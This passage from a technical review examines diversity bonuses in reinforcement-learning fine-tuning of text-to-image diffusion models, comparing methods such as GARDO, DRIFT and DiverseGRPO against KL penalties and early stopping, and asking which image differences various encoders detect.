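When a diversity bonus is applied evenly to all denoising steps, the part that depends on composition adds noise to the late steps' updates but does not bias them on average. Once a half-finished image is clearly a side view, it will receive the side view's bonus whichever way the next step goes, so that part of the bonus acts like a baseline and its contribution to the update averages out to zero. The late steps can systematically increase the bonus only through what they still control, such as colour, texture and fine detail. Where the embedding captures these, the bonus trains the late steps to vary them.

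DiverseGRPO reports that a step in the first third of generation affects diversity roughly four times as much as a later one, yet its cluster bonus goes to every step equally. DRIFT uses only the sum of its shaping rewards, so it also loses the information about when the variety arose.

Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, offer a way to decide when a reward should count. They note that prompt alignment can be judged once the rough layout exists, while fine detail can't be judged until the image is nearly clean. Earlier methods such as TempFlow-GRPO and MixGRPO concentrate training on the noisy steps, but use one schedule for all rewards. ReCAST gives each reward its own schedule:

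1. It takes images from a stronger generator and adds noise to them, up to a given level.
2. The model being trained completes each noisy image several times, and the reward model scores the results.
3. The increase in the logarithm of the average score from one noise level to the next, cleaner one measures how informative the reward is at that step.
4. Each reward's weights are then spread over the steps accordingly, while its total weight stays at the value the user chose and every step has the same combined weight.

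A diversity bonus would fit this scheme well. Suppose a side view earns a bonus of 1 and a front view earns 0, and the model draws each half the time. If a side view is turned into pure noise and the model denoises it, the average bonus is 0.5. Once the noise is low enough for the layout to survive, the average is 1. The logarithm of the average therefore rises by 0.69, entirely during the steps that settle the layout. The scheme would weight these early steps for the diversity bonus and the late steps for a reward for fine detail.

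Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two sets of four rewards, each with five different budgets. Compared with fixed weights, ReCAST improved the training rewards for one set and matched them for the other, and it raised scores on every held-out reward model. All of these rewards score one image at a time, so the results give no direct evidence about variety. A bonus that depends on the other images in its group would also be harder to schedule, because its value for a noisy side view depends on how those images turn out. The estimates would need updating as side views become more common during training.

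A simpler experiment would be to apply the bonus only to the first third of the steps. DRIFT keeps the quality and diversity advantages separate until it adds them, so it could use its normal λ for the early steps and zero for the rest. BranchGRPO is another option. Its images share a path up to a certain step and then separate, so differences in score can be attributed to the steps after the split. For a diversity bonus, the split would have to come early, because images that separate late share a layout, and comparing them could only reward differences in detail.

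## Do bonuses keep more variety than a KL penalty or early stopping?

Variety usually falls as the reward rises during fine-tuning. A method can therefore seem to preserve variety when it has merely learned less.

A method can appear to preserve variety because it has gained less reward. *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) compares DDPO with a method that mostly leaves the noisiest denoising steps alone, using a generator of celebrity faces. The study stopped DDPO at a target reward, then trained its own method to reach a similar score. With an aesthetics reward, DDPO raised the score from 5.11 to 5.55 and cut the Vendi score from 10.34 to 4.55. The new method kept the Vendi score at 9.89, but its aesthetics score was only 5.18, about 16% of DDPO's improvement. An earlier DDPO checkpoint with that aesthetics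 score might have been almost as varied. A second version of the method provides better evidence, since it reached an aesthetics score of 5.41 with a Vendi score of 9.59.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fairer test compares variety at equal reward, or reward at equal variety. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach and compares how well images match their prompts at the same Inception Score, a measure that combines image quality with variety. Its method outperformed DDPO without a diversity bonus, by changing which denoising steps it trains and dropping unpromising images partway through generation.

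To compare a bonus with early stopping, researchers have to save checkpoints throughout a run without a penalty and measure reward and variety at each one, because a developer could have stopped at any of them. The bonus beats early stopping only if its results lie above the whole curve of reward against variety formed by these checkpoints, which is much harder than beating the final checkpoint.

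A KL penalty produces a different curve for each value of β, so one setting can't represent all of them. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that a weaker initial penalty speeds up training, while a stronger one usually gives better-looking images. A strong penalty may therefore have a low reward after a fixed number of steps only because the model is still learning. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares KL weights of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 and finds no consistent benefit from the stronger penalties, although it measures reward and image quality rather than variety.

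The bonus weight λ needs a similar search, and both methods should get the same number of trial runs. The encoder used to measure variety should also differ from the one used to compute the bonus. The experiments on GARDO, DRIFT and DiverseGRPO each meet only some of these conditions.

### Adding a bonus to a penalty

The cleanest evidence for a bonus comes from training with and without it while keeping everything else the same. He et al. did this with GARDO, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. They measured diversity and quality on 200 prompts from DrawBench, a separate benchmark, with four images per prompt. HPSv3 in the table is a model of human preference that was not used in training.

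| Model | GenEval | Diversity | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 21.84 | 9.70 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.94 | 15.91 | 6.91 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 21.73 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without its bonus | 0.95 | 19.98 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 | 9.27 |

Both GRPO rows show results without division by the group's standard deviation. With that division, GRPO without a penalty scored 0.95 and had a diversity of 15.6, so removing the division helped only slightly.

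The two GARDO models have the same GenEval score, and the bonus raised diversity by 25%, above the base model's level. HPSv3 also improved. The bonus had a smaller effect when He and colleagues trained the model to write legible text in images. It raised diversity by 9%, from 19.89 to 21.60, and text accuracy was almost unchanged (0.91 and 0.92).

This result has two weaknesses. He and colleagues measure diversity with DINOv3, the same encoder that supplies the bonus, so the model may have learned to produce differences to which DINOv3 is especially sensitive. They also report one number for each model, without error bars.

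Liu and colleagues' ablation in DiverseGRPO supports the same conclusion. Restraining the early denoising steps increased diversity on its own, and adding the cluster bonus increased it substantially further at comparable quality. Raising the bonus weight from 3 to 5 made little difference late in training, and extending the restraint to more steps brought limited gains.

Passaro and colleagues provide the best comparison at equal reward. Their baseline is a fast fine-tuning method called RAM, with a KL penalty whose strength they tuned for each task. At a text accuracy of 0.96, adding average DreamSim distance as a reward produced 17% more diversity than the penalty alone, and training took 1% longer. They also measured diversity with DreamSim, so part of the gain may be specific to that encoder. Their MMD version avoids this problem because it needs no separate encoder. It increased DreamSim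 diversity by 9% at a GenEval score of 0.95, and training took 7% longer.

A bonus can therefore add variety to a model that already has a penalty, by roughly 10% to 25% in these tests.

### Replacing the penalty with a bonus

It is less clear that a bonus beats a penalty. In the GenEval experiment, the model trained with a plain KL penalty kept 99.5% of the base model's diversity, but its GenEval score rose only to 0.81. GARDO had a higher score and more diversity after the same number of steps. The Flow-GRPO experiments suggest that a penalised model can eventually reach 0.95. He and colleagues stopped at 2,000 steps, so we don't know how much diversity their penalised model would have had by then.

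The plain penalty also gave better images by most measures. It beat GARDO on HPSv3 (10.17 against 9.27), PickScore, ImageReward and predicted aesthetics, even though GARDO uses the last two to decide which images to restrain. GARDO scored higher only on CLIP's measure of agreement with the prompt, and its HPSv3 score was below the base model's. A developer who cares about general image quality might reasonably prefer the plain-penalty model despite its lower GenEval score.

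The same table gives a rough estimate of the diversity early stopping would keep. If diversity fell linearly as the GenEval score rose, the run without a penalty would have had a diversity of about 18.4 at a score of 0.81, compared with 21.73 for the penalised model. The penalty seems to preserve more diversity than early stopping here, unless the unpenalised run lost most of its diversity near the end.

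Other results suggest that variety can be lost early. He and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionNFT, a training method that doesn't use step probabilities, and this time let one penalised run continue longer.

| Model | Steps | GenEval | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.63 | 21.84 |
| DiffusionNFT, no KL penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 11.78 |
| DiffusionNFT, β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 13.87 |
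| DiffusionNFT, β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 13.70 |
| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 14.57 |

The penalised model lost over a third of its diversity while its GenEval score rose only from 0.63 to 0.72. It then gained another 0.18 on GenEval while losing almost no more diversity. A developer would have had to stop this run very early to keep much variety.

GARDO again did best on both measures, but it beat the longer penalised run by less than one point and fell more than seven points below the base model, so with this training method the bonus did not come close to restoring the original variety. The large gain on GenEval under GRPO may therefore depend as much on the training method as on the bonus.

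He and colleagues compared several KL strengths in their counting experiment. GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for GRPO without a penalty, 27% with β = 0.01 and 9% with β = 0.04. This was their only experiment with a range of penalties, and they did not report diversity for these models, so their results don't show how the strength of the penalty affects variety.

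DiverseGRPO's main comparison leaves out the KL penalty. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at nearly equal PickScores, Liu and colleagues report a DreamSim diversity of 0.152 for DiverseGRPO and 0.128 for Flow-GRPO, a gain of 19%. The gain was 14% on FLUX.1-dev, and 14% when HPSv3 replaced PickScore as the reward. DiverseGRPO's images also stayed closer to the base model's, with an FID of 43.1 in the first comparison, against 56.2 for Flow-GRPO.

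Liu and colleagues considered it infeasible to compare the full curves because the penalised model learned too slowly. Slow learning is a practical drawback, but it doesn't show how varied the penalised model's outputs would be at the same quality. Their method also includes the early-step restraint, so the 14% to 19% figure compares a model with both a bonus and a restraint to a model with neither. They don't report the base model's DreamSim diversity, which would show how much variety both models had lost.

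### How much of the base model's variety survives

Liu and colleagues make the broadest comparison in the DRIFT paper, testing two base models with two reward models, PickScore and HPSv2. They generate 40 images for each of 40 prompts and measure diversity by the average squared DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt, the same average with CLIP, the Vendi score, and recall.

Recall here estimates how much of the base model's range the tuned model still covers. Liu and colleagues draw a sphere around each of the tuned model's images in the embedding space, just large enough to reach that image's tenth-nearest neighbour among the tuned model's images. Recall is the share of the base model's images that fall inside at least one sphere. If the tuned model generates only front views, the base model's side views fall outside the spheres and lower recall.

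The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore. GRPO-KL is GRPO with a KL penalty, Nabla-GFlowNet aims to sample images in proportion to their reward, and CADS involves no fine-tuning. The rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | DreamSim diversity | Recall | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.647 | 1.00 | 72.7 | 0.17 |
| CADS | 0.687 | 0.70 | 75.7 | 0.16 |
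| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.07 | 36.2 | 0.74 |
| GRPO-KL | 0.401 | 0.08 | 39.1 | 0.74 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.397 | 0.09 | 38.9 | 0.71 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 0.14 | 43.1 | 0.85 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 0.13 | 42.6 | 0.86 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.17 | 44.0 | 0.91 |

DRIFT has the most variety of any fine-tuned model here, along with the highest reward, but it still has less variety than the base model. GRPO lost 0.271 of the base model's DreamSim diversity and DRIFT lost 0.178, so DRIFT avoided about a third of the loss. It avoided only about a ninth of the loss in recall. The paper's largest advertised improvement, 81%, is the average relative gain in recall in this setting, and it is so large mainly because the competing methods had such low recall.

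If fine-tuning makes every image glossier, the base model's images can fall outside the spheres even when the poses and viewpoints survive, so a recall of 0.17 doesn't mean that 83% of the compositions have vanished. The base model's perfect recall is also too high a baseline. Liu and colleagues give the base model an FID of exactly 0.00 as well, so they apparently compare its images with themselves. A fresh sample from the same model would probably have a recall below 1. CADS has a recall of only 0.70, even though it is more varied than the base model on the other measures.

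Forty images can't have a Vendi score above 40, so a score of 72.7 must come from pooling images from different prompts. With 40 prompts, GRPO's score of 36.2 could therefore reflect almost no variety within a prompt, although its DreamSim diversity shows that some remained.

More distance between images doesn't always bring more recall, which measures how much of what the base model could draw is still covered. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, DRIFT's images were much further apart than GRPO-KL's (DreamSim diversity of 0.570 against 0.415), but recall was almost the same (0.297 against 0.295). However, DRIFT also had a far higher reward (0.92 against 0.55), and GRPO-KL's recall might have fallen if its reward had risen that far.

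### Was the KL penalty strong enough?

In the DRIFT experiments, GRPO-KL uses a single penalty weight of 0.001. With PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this penalty increased DreamSim diversity by only 0.025 and didn't reduce the reward. He et al. used weights 10 and 40 times as large on the same base model, though with different rewards. The experiments therefore show DRIFT's lead over GRPO-KL only at this one setting, which is probably too weak, because a developer could have raised the weight and kept more variety before giving up much reward.

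GRPO's low reward is also surprising, because GRPO trains only on the reward, while DRIFT has a second goal and still scored far higher. The bonus may help the model explore and find better images. Or Liu and colleagues may have trained or tuned the GRPO baseline less well, in which case a better run would narrow the gap.

DRIFT's comparison covers early stopping because Liu and colleagues plot reward against diversity for checkpoints saved throughout each run. They report that DRIFT preserves more diversity than GRPO-KL at the same reward. To measure the gain in diversity, they choose a DRIFT checkpoint whose reward slightly exceeds the other method's and compare diversity there. They measure the gain in reward the same way, using a DRIFT checkpoint with slightly higher diversity.

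It is unclear how the published percentages relate to this procedure. They equal the average differences between the rows of the main table, where DRIFT's reward is 0.91 and GRPO's is 0.74. If each row describes one checkpoint, DRIFT leads on both reward and diversity, which is a stronger result than higher diversity at equal reward. But if DRIFT's row combines one checkpoint's diversity with another's reward, no single model achieved both.

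In an ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, the bonus alone improved on GRPO by 49.8% in DreamSim diversity, 49.3% in recall and 55.0% in reward. DRIFT's gains over GRPO in the main results for this setting are the same, so those results apparently come from the bonus without DRIFT's image selection or prompt noise. Adding those two parts moved images further apart, raising the gain in DreamSim diversity to 83.5%, but barely changed the gain in recall, which was 49.6%.

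However, the rows of the ablation can't all use the same baseline for reward. The ablation lists a 127% improvement in reward for the full method. Starting from GRPO's 0.593, that would be a reward of 1.35 on a scale that ends at 1.

The prompts were also narrow. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the names of 45 common animals, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on descriptions of objects and scenes. They later tested the models on 100 and 200 prompts, and DRIFT still had the highest DreamSim diversity in every setting. They list one random seed for all training runs, so the error bars probably reflect repeated sampling from the same trained models, and results could vary more between training runs.

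Other methods beat DRIFT on some measures. In the original tests, GRPO-KL had slightly higher recall on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv2 (0.090 against 0.088), and DiverseGRPO had a higher Vendi score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the same reward (48.7 against 45.9). In every setting of the larger tests, at least one other method stayed closer to the base model than DRIFT did, as measured by FID. With PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, GRPO-KL's FID was 18.1 and DRIFT's was 22.1. A user who wants to recover the original distribution might therefore choose a different method from one who wants varied images for each prompt.

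### GARDO and DiverseGRPO in other researchers' hands

The DRIFT experiments also tested GARDO and DiverseGRPO independently. Both had higher DreamSim diversity and higher reward than GRPO-KL in all four combinations of base model and reward, but higher recall and Vendi scores in only two. With HPSv2 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, their Vendi scores were 31.7 and 31.5, lower than GRPO-KL's 35.7 and even plain GRPO's 33.8. The bonuses thus reliably increased the distance between images for the same prompt, but only sometimes increased the variety of the pooled images.

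Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a second test in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, which introduces the method Uni-TMPO. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on three rewards and measured diversity as the average cosine distance between DINOv2 embeddings. Each cell in the table gives the training reward, then diversity.

| Model | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.647 / 0.211 | 0.591 / 0.215 | 22.60 / 0.214 |
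| Flow-GRPO | 0.946 / 0.198 | 0.944 / 0.211 | 24.23 / 0.212 |
| GARDO | 0.926 / 0.235 | 0.934 / 0.231 | 23.98 / 0.209 |
| Uni-TMPO | 0.954 / 0.248 | 0.951 / 0.235 | 24.30 / 0.258 |

On GenEval and text accuracy, GARDO's images were more varied than Flow-GRPO's and even the base model's, with a small loss in reward. This supports He and colleagues' result on a different generator. With PickScore, GARDO had a lower reward than Flow-GRPO and 0.003 less diversity. That diversity difference is too small to mean much without error bars, but the bonus brought no visible benefit.

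This disagrees with the DRIFT paper, where GARDO's images were clearly more varied than those from GRPO with PickScore. The two papers use different generators and encoders. The choice of measure also matters, since GARDO is more varied than Flow-GRPO on all three rewards by Ma and colleagues' other measure, which is based on near-duplicates in the generator's compressed image representation.

Flow-GRPO also lost very little diversity here, so a bonus had less loss to prevent. Diversity fell by 6% on GenEval and by less than 2% with PickScore, whereas He and colleagues found a drop of more than 25% on GenEval with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

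Uni-TMPO beat GARDO on reward and diversity in all three tasks without a diversity bonus. It turns the rewards in a group into target probabilities, with higher targets for better images, and trains the model's relative probabilities to match them. Two equally good images have the same target, so if one is less likely under the model, the update makes it relatively more likely, without measuring how different the images look. Ma and colleagues tested their own method against their own runs of GARDO, so its lead needs confirmation. The result still suggests that developers have options for keeping variety other than a bonus, a KL penalty or early stopping.

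### The comparison that is still missing

No study has compared a diversity bonus alone with a full range of KL penalty strengths while tracking every run throughout and measuring variety at equal reward. The DRIFT experiments track whole runs and seem to test the bonus alone, but they use only one weak penalty. Passaro and colleagues tune the penalty carefully, but their method keeps the penalty and adds a distribution reward. GARDO's test with and without the bonus includes a penalty in both models, and He and colleagues tested the bonus alone only in a toy example.

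The missing experiment would train one base model on one reward, with perhaps five values of the KL weight β and no bonus, then five values of the bonus weight λ and no KL penalty. The run with β = 0 would supply the checkpoints for early stopping. The experiment would measure variety with an encoder unrelated to the bonus, and recall against a fresh sample from the base model. At the 32 hours per run that Jena and colleagues estimated, ten runs would take about 320 hours on one H100, or about 960 with three random seeds. Shrinking the finished models' LoRA weights would test another way to move them back towards the base model, without further training.

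## Which differences the embedding can see

A diversity bonus can reward only the differences that change an image's embedding. If an encoder gives a front view and a side view of a dog nearly the same vector, the bonus treats them as duplicates, however the method divides credit. DRIFT and DiverseGRPO use DreamSim, GARDO uses DINOv3, and the methods based on reference images mostly use Inception-v3 or CLIP.

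The differences an encoder captures depend largely on its training, which preserves information useful for the training task and weakens the rest. Few studies have directly tested whether encoders capture pose, colour, background or object count, so much of what follows is inferred from how each encoder was trained.

### Encoders that learned from labels and captions

Google researchers trained Inception-v3 to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, more than 100 of them dog breeds. A beagle gets the same label whether it sits or runs, so the features should encode pose and viewpoint only as a by-product of classification. The FIDgrad experiments suggest that these features can be narrow, since most of the improvement in FID did not carry over to other encoders.

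OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images, pulling each image's vector towards the vector of its caption. CLIP should therefore register what people mention in captions, such as the subject, the setting, the style or a named action like jumping. Captions seldom give the camera angle or the dog's position in the frame. Li and colleagues note that CLIP-based scores of agreement with the prompt often saturate on compositional prompts, which specify details such as counts and spatial relations. This suggests that CLIP is weak on object count and layout, but the evidence is indirect because the scores depend on the text vector as well as the image vector.

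*Scendi Score* (2024) takes advantage of CLIP's link to text to split the variety in a set of image embeddings into a part that comes from the prompts and a part that comes from the generator. In a GRPO group, every image has the same prompt, so there is no variety from the prompts to remove.

### Encoders that learned to match altered copies

DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn without labels. Training takes several crops of one photograph, alters them at random, and teaches a student network to match a teacher network's output for a different crop. These alterations include colour changes, so the embedding probably records little about colour grading. *HERO* (2026), which adapts the DINOv3 recipe to microscope images of tissue, also alters the colours in the student's crops. DINOv2's public training code also mirrors images at random, so a dog facing left and the same dog facing right may get similar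 vectors. Matching crops of different sizes could also give a close-up and a wide shot similar vectors.

DINOv3 applies this approach at a much larger scale. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, then distilled it into smaller versions.

SSCD is a copy detector, so it has to recognise a picture even after someone has cropped, recoloured or written over it. Li and colleagues describe its features as insensitive to photometric changes, such as brightness and colour, but sensitive to semantic and compositional differences. This description reflects the intended design rather than a test result. They also observe that their sampling method made images more varied in style, which the Vendi score on SSCD features may not fully reflect.

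SSCD has another drawback as a measure of variety within a prompt. Its training spreads out the embeddings of images that are not copies, including two separate front views of a dog. This may explain why the generators that Li and colleagues tested started close to the maximum score. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) also uses SSCD features to measure variety within a prompt.

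### Encoders tuned on human judgements

LPIPS, from 2018, compares two images position by position, using the internal features of an image classifier. It weights those features to match people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to the original. It therefore responds to blur, texture, local colour and shifts in position. It is less useful for grading larger differences, because a dog in a new pose and a completely different picture both fail to line up with the original.

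DreamSim's developers wanted a measure that also captured layout, pose and content. According to Liu and colleagues' DRIFT paper, DreamSim joins the embeddings of CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO and is fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity. Its developers found that it depends heavily on foreground objects and semantic content, and is also sensitive to colour and layout. A DreamSim bonus should therefore reward a new subject more than a new background, but it will also give some reward for a change of colour.

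*Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) uses a version of DreamSim with a single DINO backbone, so its scores are not comparable with those from the version with three backbones.

*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer encoder, TPIPS, as a vision-language model, fine-tuned on human judgements, that compares images in one aspect named in words rather than by overall similarity. Two images can be close in "lighting" and far apart in "pose". Someone still has to name the aspect, much as Multi-Axis Max@K requires a list of categories.

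### The generator's own latent space

Most image generators work in a compressed representation produced by an autoencoder, which is trained to shrink an image and rebuild it accurately. The representation therefore has to keep colour, texture and position, whether or not a person would care about them.

This may be enough for finding near-duplicates. Ma and colleagues scored seven models with a measure based on these latents and with DINOv2 cosine distance. On the GenEval task, both measures ranked all seven in the same order. On text accuracy, GARDO ranked fourth by the latent measure and second by DINOv2. With PickScore as the reward, GARDO and Flow-GRPO swapped places between the two measures. Both measures always ranked Uni-TMPO first and TreeGRPO, another method without a diversity bonus, last.

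### Four dogs in two sets

Suppose one set contains four copies of a dog photograph that differ only in colour grading, and a second set shows the same dog in four poses from four viewpoints, all with the same grading. Someone choosing a picture would probably call the second set more varied. The table gives each encoder's expected ranking of the two sets, inferred from its training task rather than measured.

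| Encoder | More varied set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD | Poses, by a wide margin | A recoloured copy is still a copy |
| DINOv2, DINOv3 | Poses | Training changes colours at random |
| DreamSim | Poses, with some credit for colour | It responds to both |
| LPIPS | Probably poses | Regrading leaves the edges in place |
| Inception-v3 | Probably poses, by a small margin | All eight images show one breed |
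| CLIP | Poses, if a caption would name them | Captions rarely give the viewpoint |
| Generator's latents | Either | Regrading changes the whole image |
| TPIPS | Depends on the aspect named | "Colour" and "pose" give opposite answers |

Pixel values show why either a new color grade or a moved dog could change the latents more. On a scale from 0 to 1, a grade that shifts every pixel by 0.25 produces a mean squared difference of 0.0625. If the dog fills a tenth of the frame and moves to a new place, about a fifth of the pixels change. If each of those changes by 0.5, the mean squared difference is 0.05, less than for the new grade. Latents differ from pixels but have to preserve much of the same information.

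An embedding that ranks the two sets correctly can still give a poor training signal, because GRPO compares images within one group. If a model has collapsed so far that the images in a group differ only in colour grading, DreamSim gives them small but unequal distances, and DRIFT's separate normalisation scales these up into full-sized advantages. The update then rewards the most unusual grading. An encoder that is barely sensitive to colour protects against this only while the images in the group still differ in pose.

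### One vector per image or one per patch

Encoders such as DINOv2 divide an image into small square patches and produce a vector for each patch, along with one global vector for the whole image. He and colleagues use one vector per image in GARDO. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* computes an average cosine distance from the patch vectors and a Vendi score from the global ones.

Patch vectors carry more information about layout, but comparing them can discard it, depending on the method. For example, suppose two images each have four patches, one showing a dog and three showing grass, but the dog is in a different patch in each image. Suppose also that the vectors for dog and grass are orthogonal.

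- Comparing patches in the same position, two of the four match, so the distance is 0.5.
- Comparing every patch with every patch, the average similarity is (1 + 9)/16 = 0.625, so the distance is 0.375. An exact copy of the first image also gets 0.375.

The second method does not detect the move. Averaging over all pairs of patches gives the same result as averaging each image's patch vectors and then comparing the two averages, which discards position. Real patch vectors also contain some information about their surroundings, so in practice some information about position remains.

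Comparing matching positions has the opposite fault, because moving the dog by one patch counts as much as moving it across the frame. A model could therefore earn the bonus by shifting the camera slightly.

The quality of the patch vectors matters too. HERO reports, from the DINOv3 work, that long training keeps improving the image-level embedding while the similarities between patches lose their local structure. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) introduces Gram anchoring to prevent this, which keeps the matrix of similarities between the student's patches close to the matrix from a frozen reference network. In HERO, that reference is a checkpoint from before the decline began. Gram anchoring would help a bonus based on DINOv3 patches, but should matter much less for one based on the global vector.

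### How distance and bandwidth can undo a good encoder

Suppose an encoder compares the dog images well, giving the regraded copies a cosine similarity of 0.98 and the different poses 0.80. The reward for each kind of difference still depends on the formula that converts similarity into distance.

| Distance | Regraded pair | Posed pair | Colour credit as a share of pose credit |
|---|---|---|---|
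| One minus cosine similarity | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Straight-line distance | 0.20 | 0.63 | 32% |
| One minus Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 11% |
| One minus Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 22% |
| One minus Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.1 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 86% |

With the narrowest kernel, a new colour grade adds almost as much to the bonus as a new pose, although the poses are ten times as far apart in the encoder's embedding space. Euclidean distance also gives small differences disproportionate weight, because it is proportional to the square root of one minus the cosine similarity.

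An experiment in *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models* (2025) illustrates a different problem, which arises with a wide kernel. De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce less likely images for the prompt "A creative architecture." They warn that choosing a diversity measure for images is not trivial, and that the Vendi score also requires choosing a kernel and features. With Inception-v3 features and one kernel setting, 300 images from the base model had a Vendi score of 1.53. The score was 1.70 ± 0.08 after one round of fine-tuning and 1.63 ± 0.07 after two.

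The absolute score of 1.53 gives very little information about the buildings, because it depends heavily on the kernel's width. Taken literally, it means that 300 pictures of buildings contain about one and a half distinct images. If every pair were equally similar, that score would correspond to a similarity of about 0.96. Shrinking a Gaussian kernel to a quarter of its width would raise each similarity to the sixteenth power, and the same images would then score about 36.

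The published kernel is also hard to reconcile with the result. It multiplies the distance between embeddings by 50 before taking the negative exponential, so a similarity of 0.96 requires a distance below 0.001. Inception embeddings of different images are normally much farther apart. De Santi and colleagues may have rescaled the embeddings or used 50 as a width.

### What people count as variety

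The most direct test of these scores is to compare them with human judgements. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) first had to find a question people could answer consistently. They built pairs of image sets with known answers for ten concept-attribute combinations and asked raters which set in each pair was more diverse.

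| Question | Correct, sets of 4 | Correct, sets of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which is more diverse in the named attribute? | 82.5% | 53.3% |

For sets of eight, accuracy rose to 77.9% when raters first counted the variants in each set. Some sets held the attribute fixed while changing the concept, and raters who called these sets diverse were wrong only under a definition they hadn't been given. The low scores in the first row therefore don't show that people are bad at seeing variety. People have no single standard for "more varied" that an encoder could match.

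A difference in wording may not be visible in the image. One test set was supposed to contain eight kinds of chair, but every rater counted three or four, because materials such as metal, iron and aluminium looked much the same. DPP-GRPO's reward is based on text, so it can also count differences that don't show in the images.

In the main study, 20 raters compared five generators on 86 combinations of concept and attribute, such as the colour of an apple, and gave 24,591 judgements including the pilots. With a suitable embedding, the Vendi score agreed with the raters about 65% of the time, and 80% when the two generators differed more. Disagreement among the raters probably explains little of the remaining mismatch, since Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was above 0.8 throughout. The Vendi score is therefore more reliable for detecting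 a large loss of variety than for ranking two similar methods, and most of the diversity bonuses differ only modestly from each other.

The choice of encoder can also change which method scores best. T-DIG trains a language model to write four prompts that vary one requested aspect, and a frozen generator renders them as images. Khanuja and colleagues compare T-DIG with CADS, a training-free method. The table gives Vendi scores rescaled to between 0 and 1.

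| Generator and method | TPIPS | DINOv2 | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, CADS | 0.293 | 0.502 | 0.540 |
| Qwen-Image, T-DIG before training | 0.268 | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Qwen-Image, T-DIG | 0.379 | 0.542 | 0.452 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, CADS | 0.284 | 0.516 | 0.520 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, T-DIG before training | 0.283 | 0.419 | 0.379 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, T-DIG | 0.346 | 0.561 | 0.469 |

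DreamSim ranks CADS first on both generators, while DINOv2 and TPIPS rank T-DIG first. TPIPS measures only the requested aspect, which CADS is never given, so it favours T-DIG, but DINOv2 does not have this bias. On Qwen-Image, CADS lowered prompt agreement from 0.889 to 0.808, compared with 0.859 for T-DIG, so some of its extra DreamSim distance may come from images that match the prompt less closely. Human raters found T-DIG's sets more varied in the requested aspect than each competing method's in 64% to 96% of comparisons.

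In the DRIFT experiments, measured diversity also depended on the embedding. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium models trained with plain GRPO on PickScore and on HPSv2 had nearly the same DreamSim diversity (0.376 and 0.387), but CLIP diversity was 46% higher for the HPSv2 model.

### Training with one encoder and measuring with another

T-DIG also shows that a gain can carry over to encoders not used in the reward. Its diversity reward is the TPIPS Vendi score of a set of four images. GRPO compares complete sets, so the set-level score does not cancel. On Qwen-Image, training raised this score by 41%, while the DINOv2 and DreamSim scores rose by 49% and 51%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the gains were 22%, 34% and 24%.

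This is encouraging, but T-DIG can change an image only through its prompt. A fine-tuned generator can also alter fine texture or colour in ways that no prompt describes, so it has more ways to exploit one encoder's quirks. Even with only prompts to adjust, T-DIG's training needed several safeguards. Without a length penalty, the language model wrote long prompts that added variety outside the requested aspect. Khanuja and colleagues also added a human-preference term because a model can raise its prompt-agreement score by having the prompt printed in the image.

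There is less evidence for fine-tuned generators. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, DRIFT's lead over GRPO in diversity was 50% when measured with DreamSim, the encoder used in its training, and 29% with CLIP. CLIP is not a fully independent check because it is one of DreamSim's components. Passaro and colleagues' MMD reward, computed in the generator's latent space, also raised diversity as measured by DreamSim, so a latent-space reward can produce differences that a perceptual encoder can detect.

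No one appears to have run a controlled comparison of encoders as rewards. Such a comparison would train one generator several times with the same bonus and change only the encoder, for example from DreamSim to DINOv3 to SSCD. DRIFT would be a convenient starting point because its separate normalisation largely removes differences in scale between encoders. Each resulting model would then need a score from every encoder, and from people counting the poses, viewpoints and backgrounds in each set. For now, the choice of DreamSim for DRIFT and DINOv3 for GARDO rests on plausible arguments about what those encoders detect.

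## Real variety or superficial difference?

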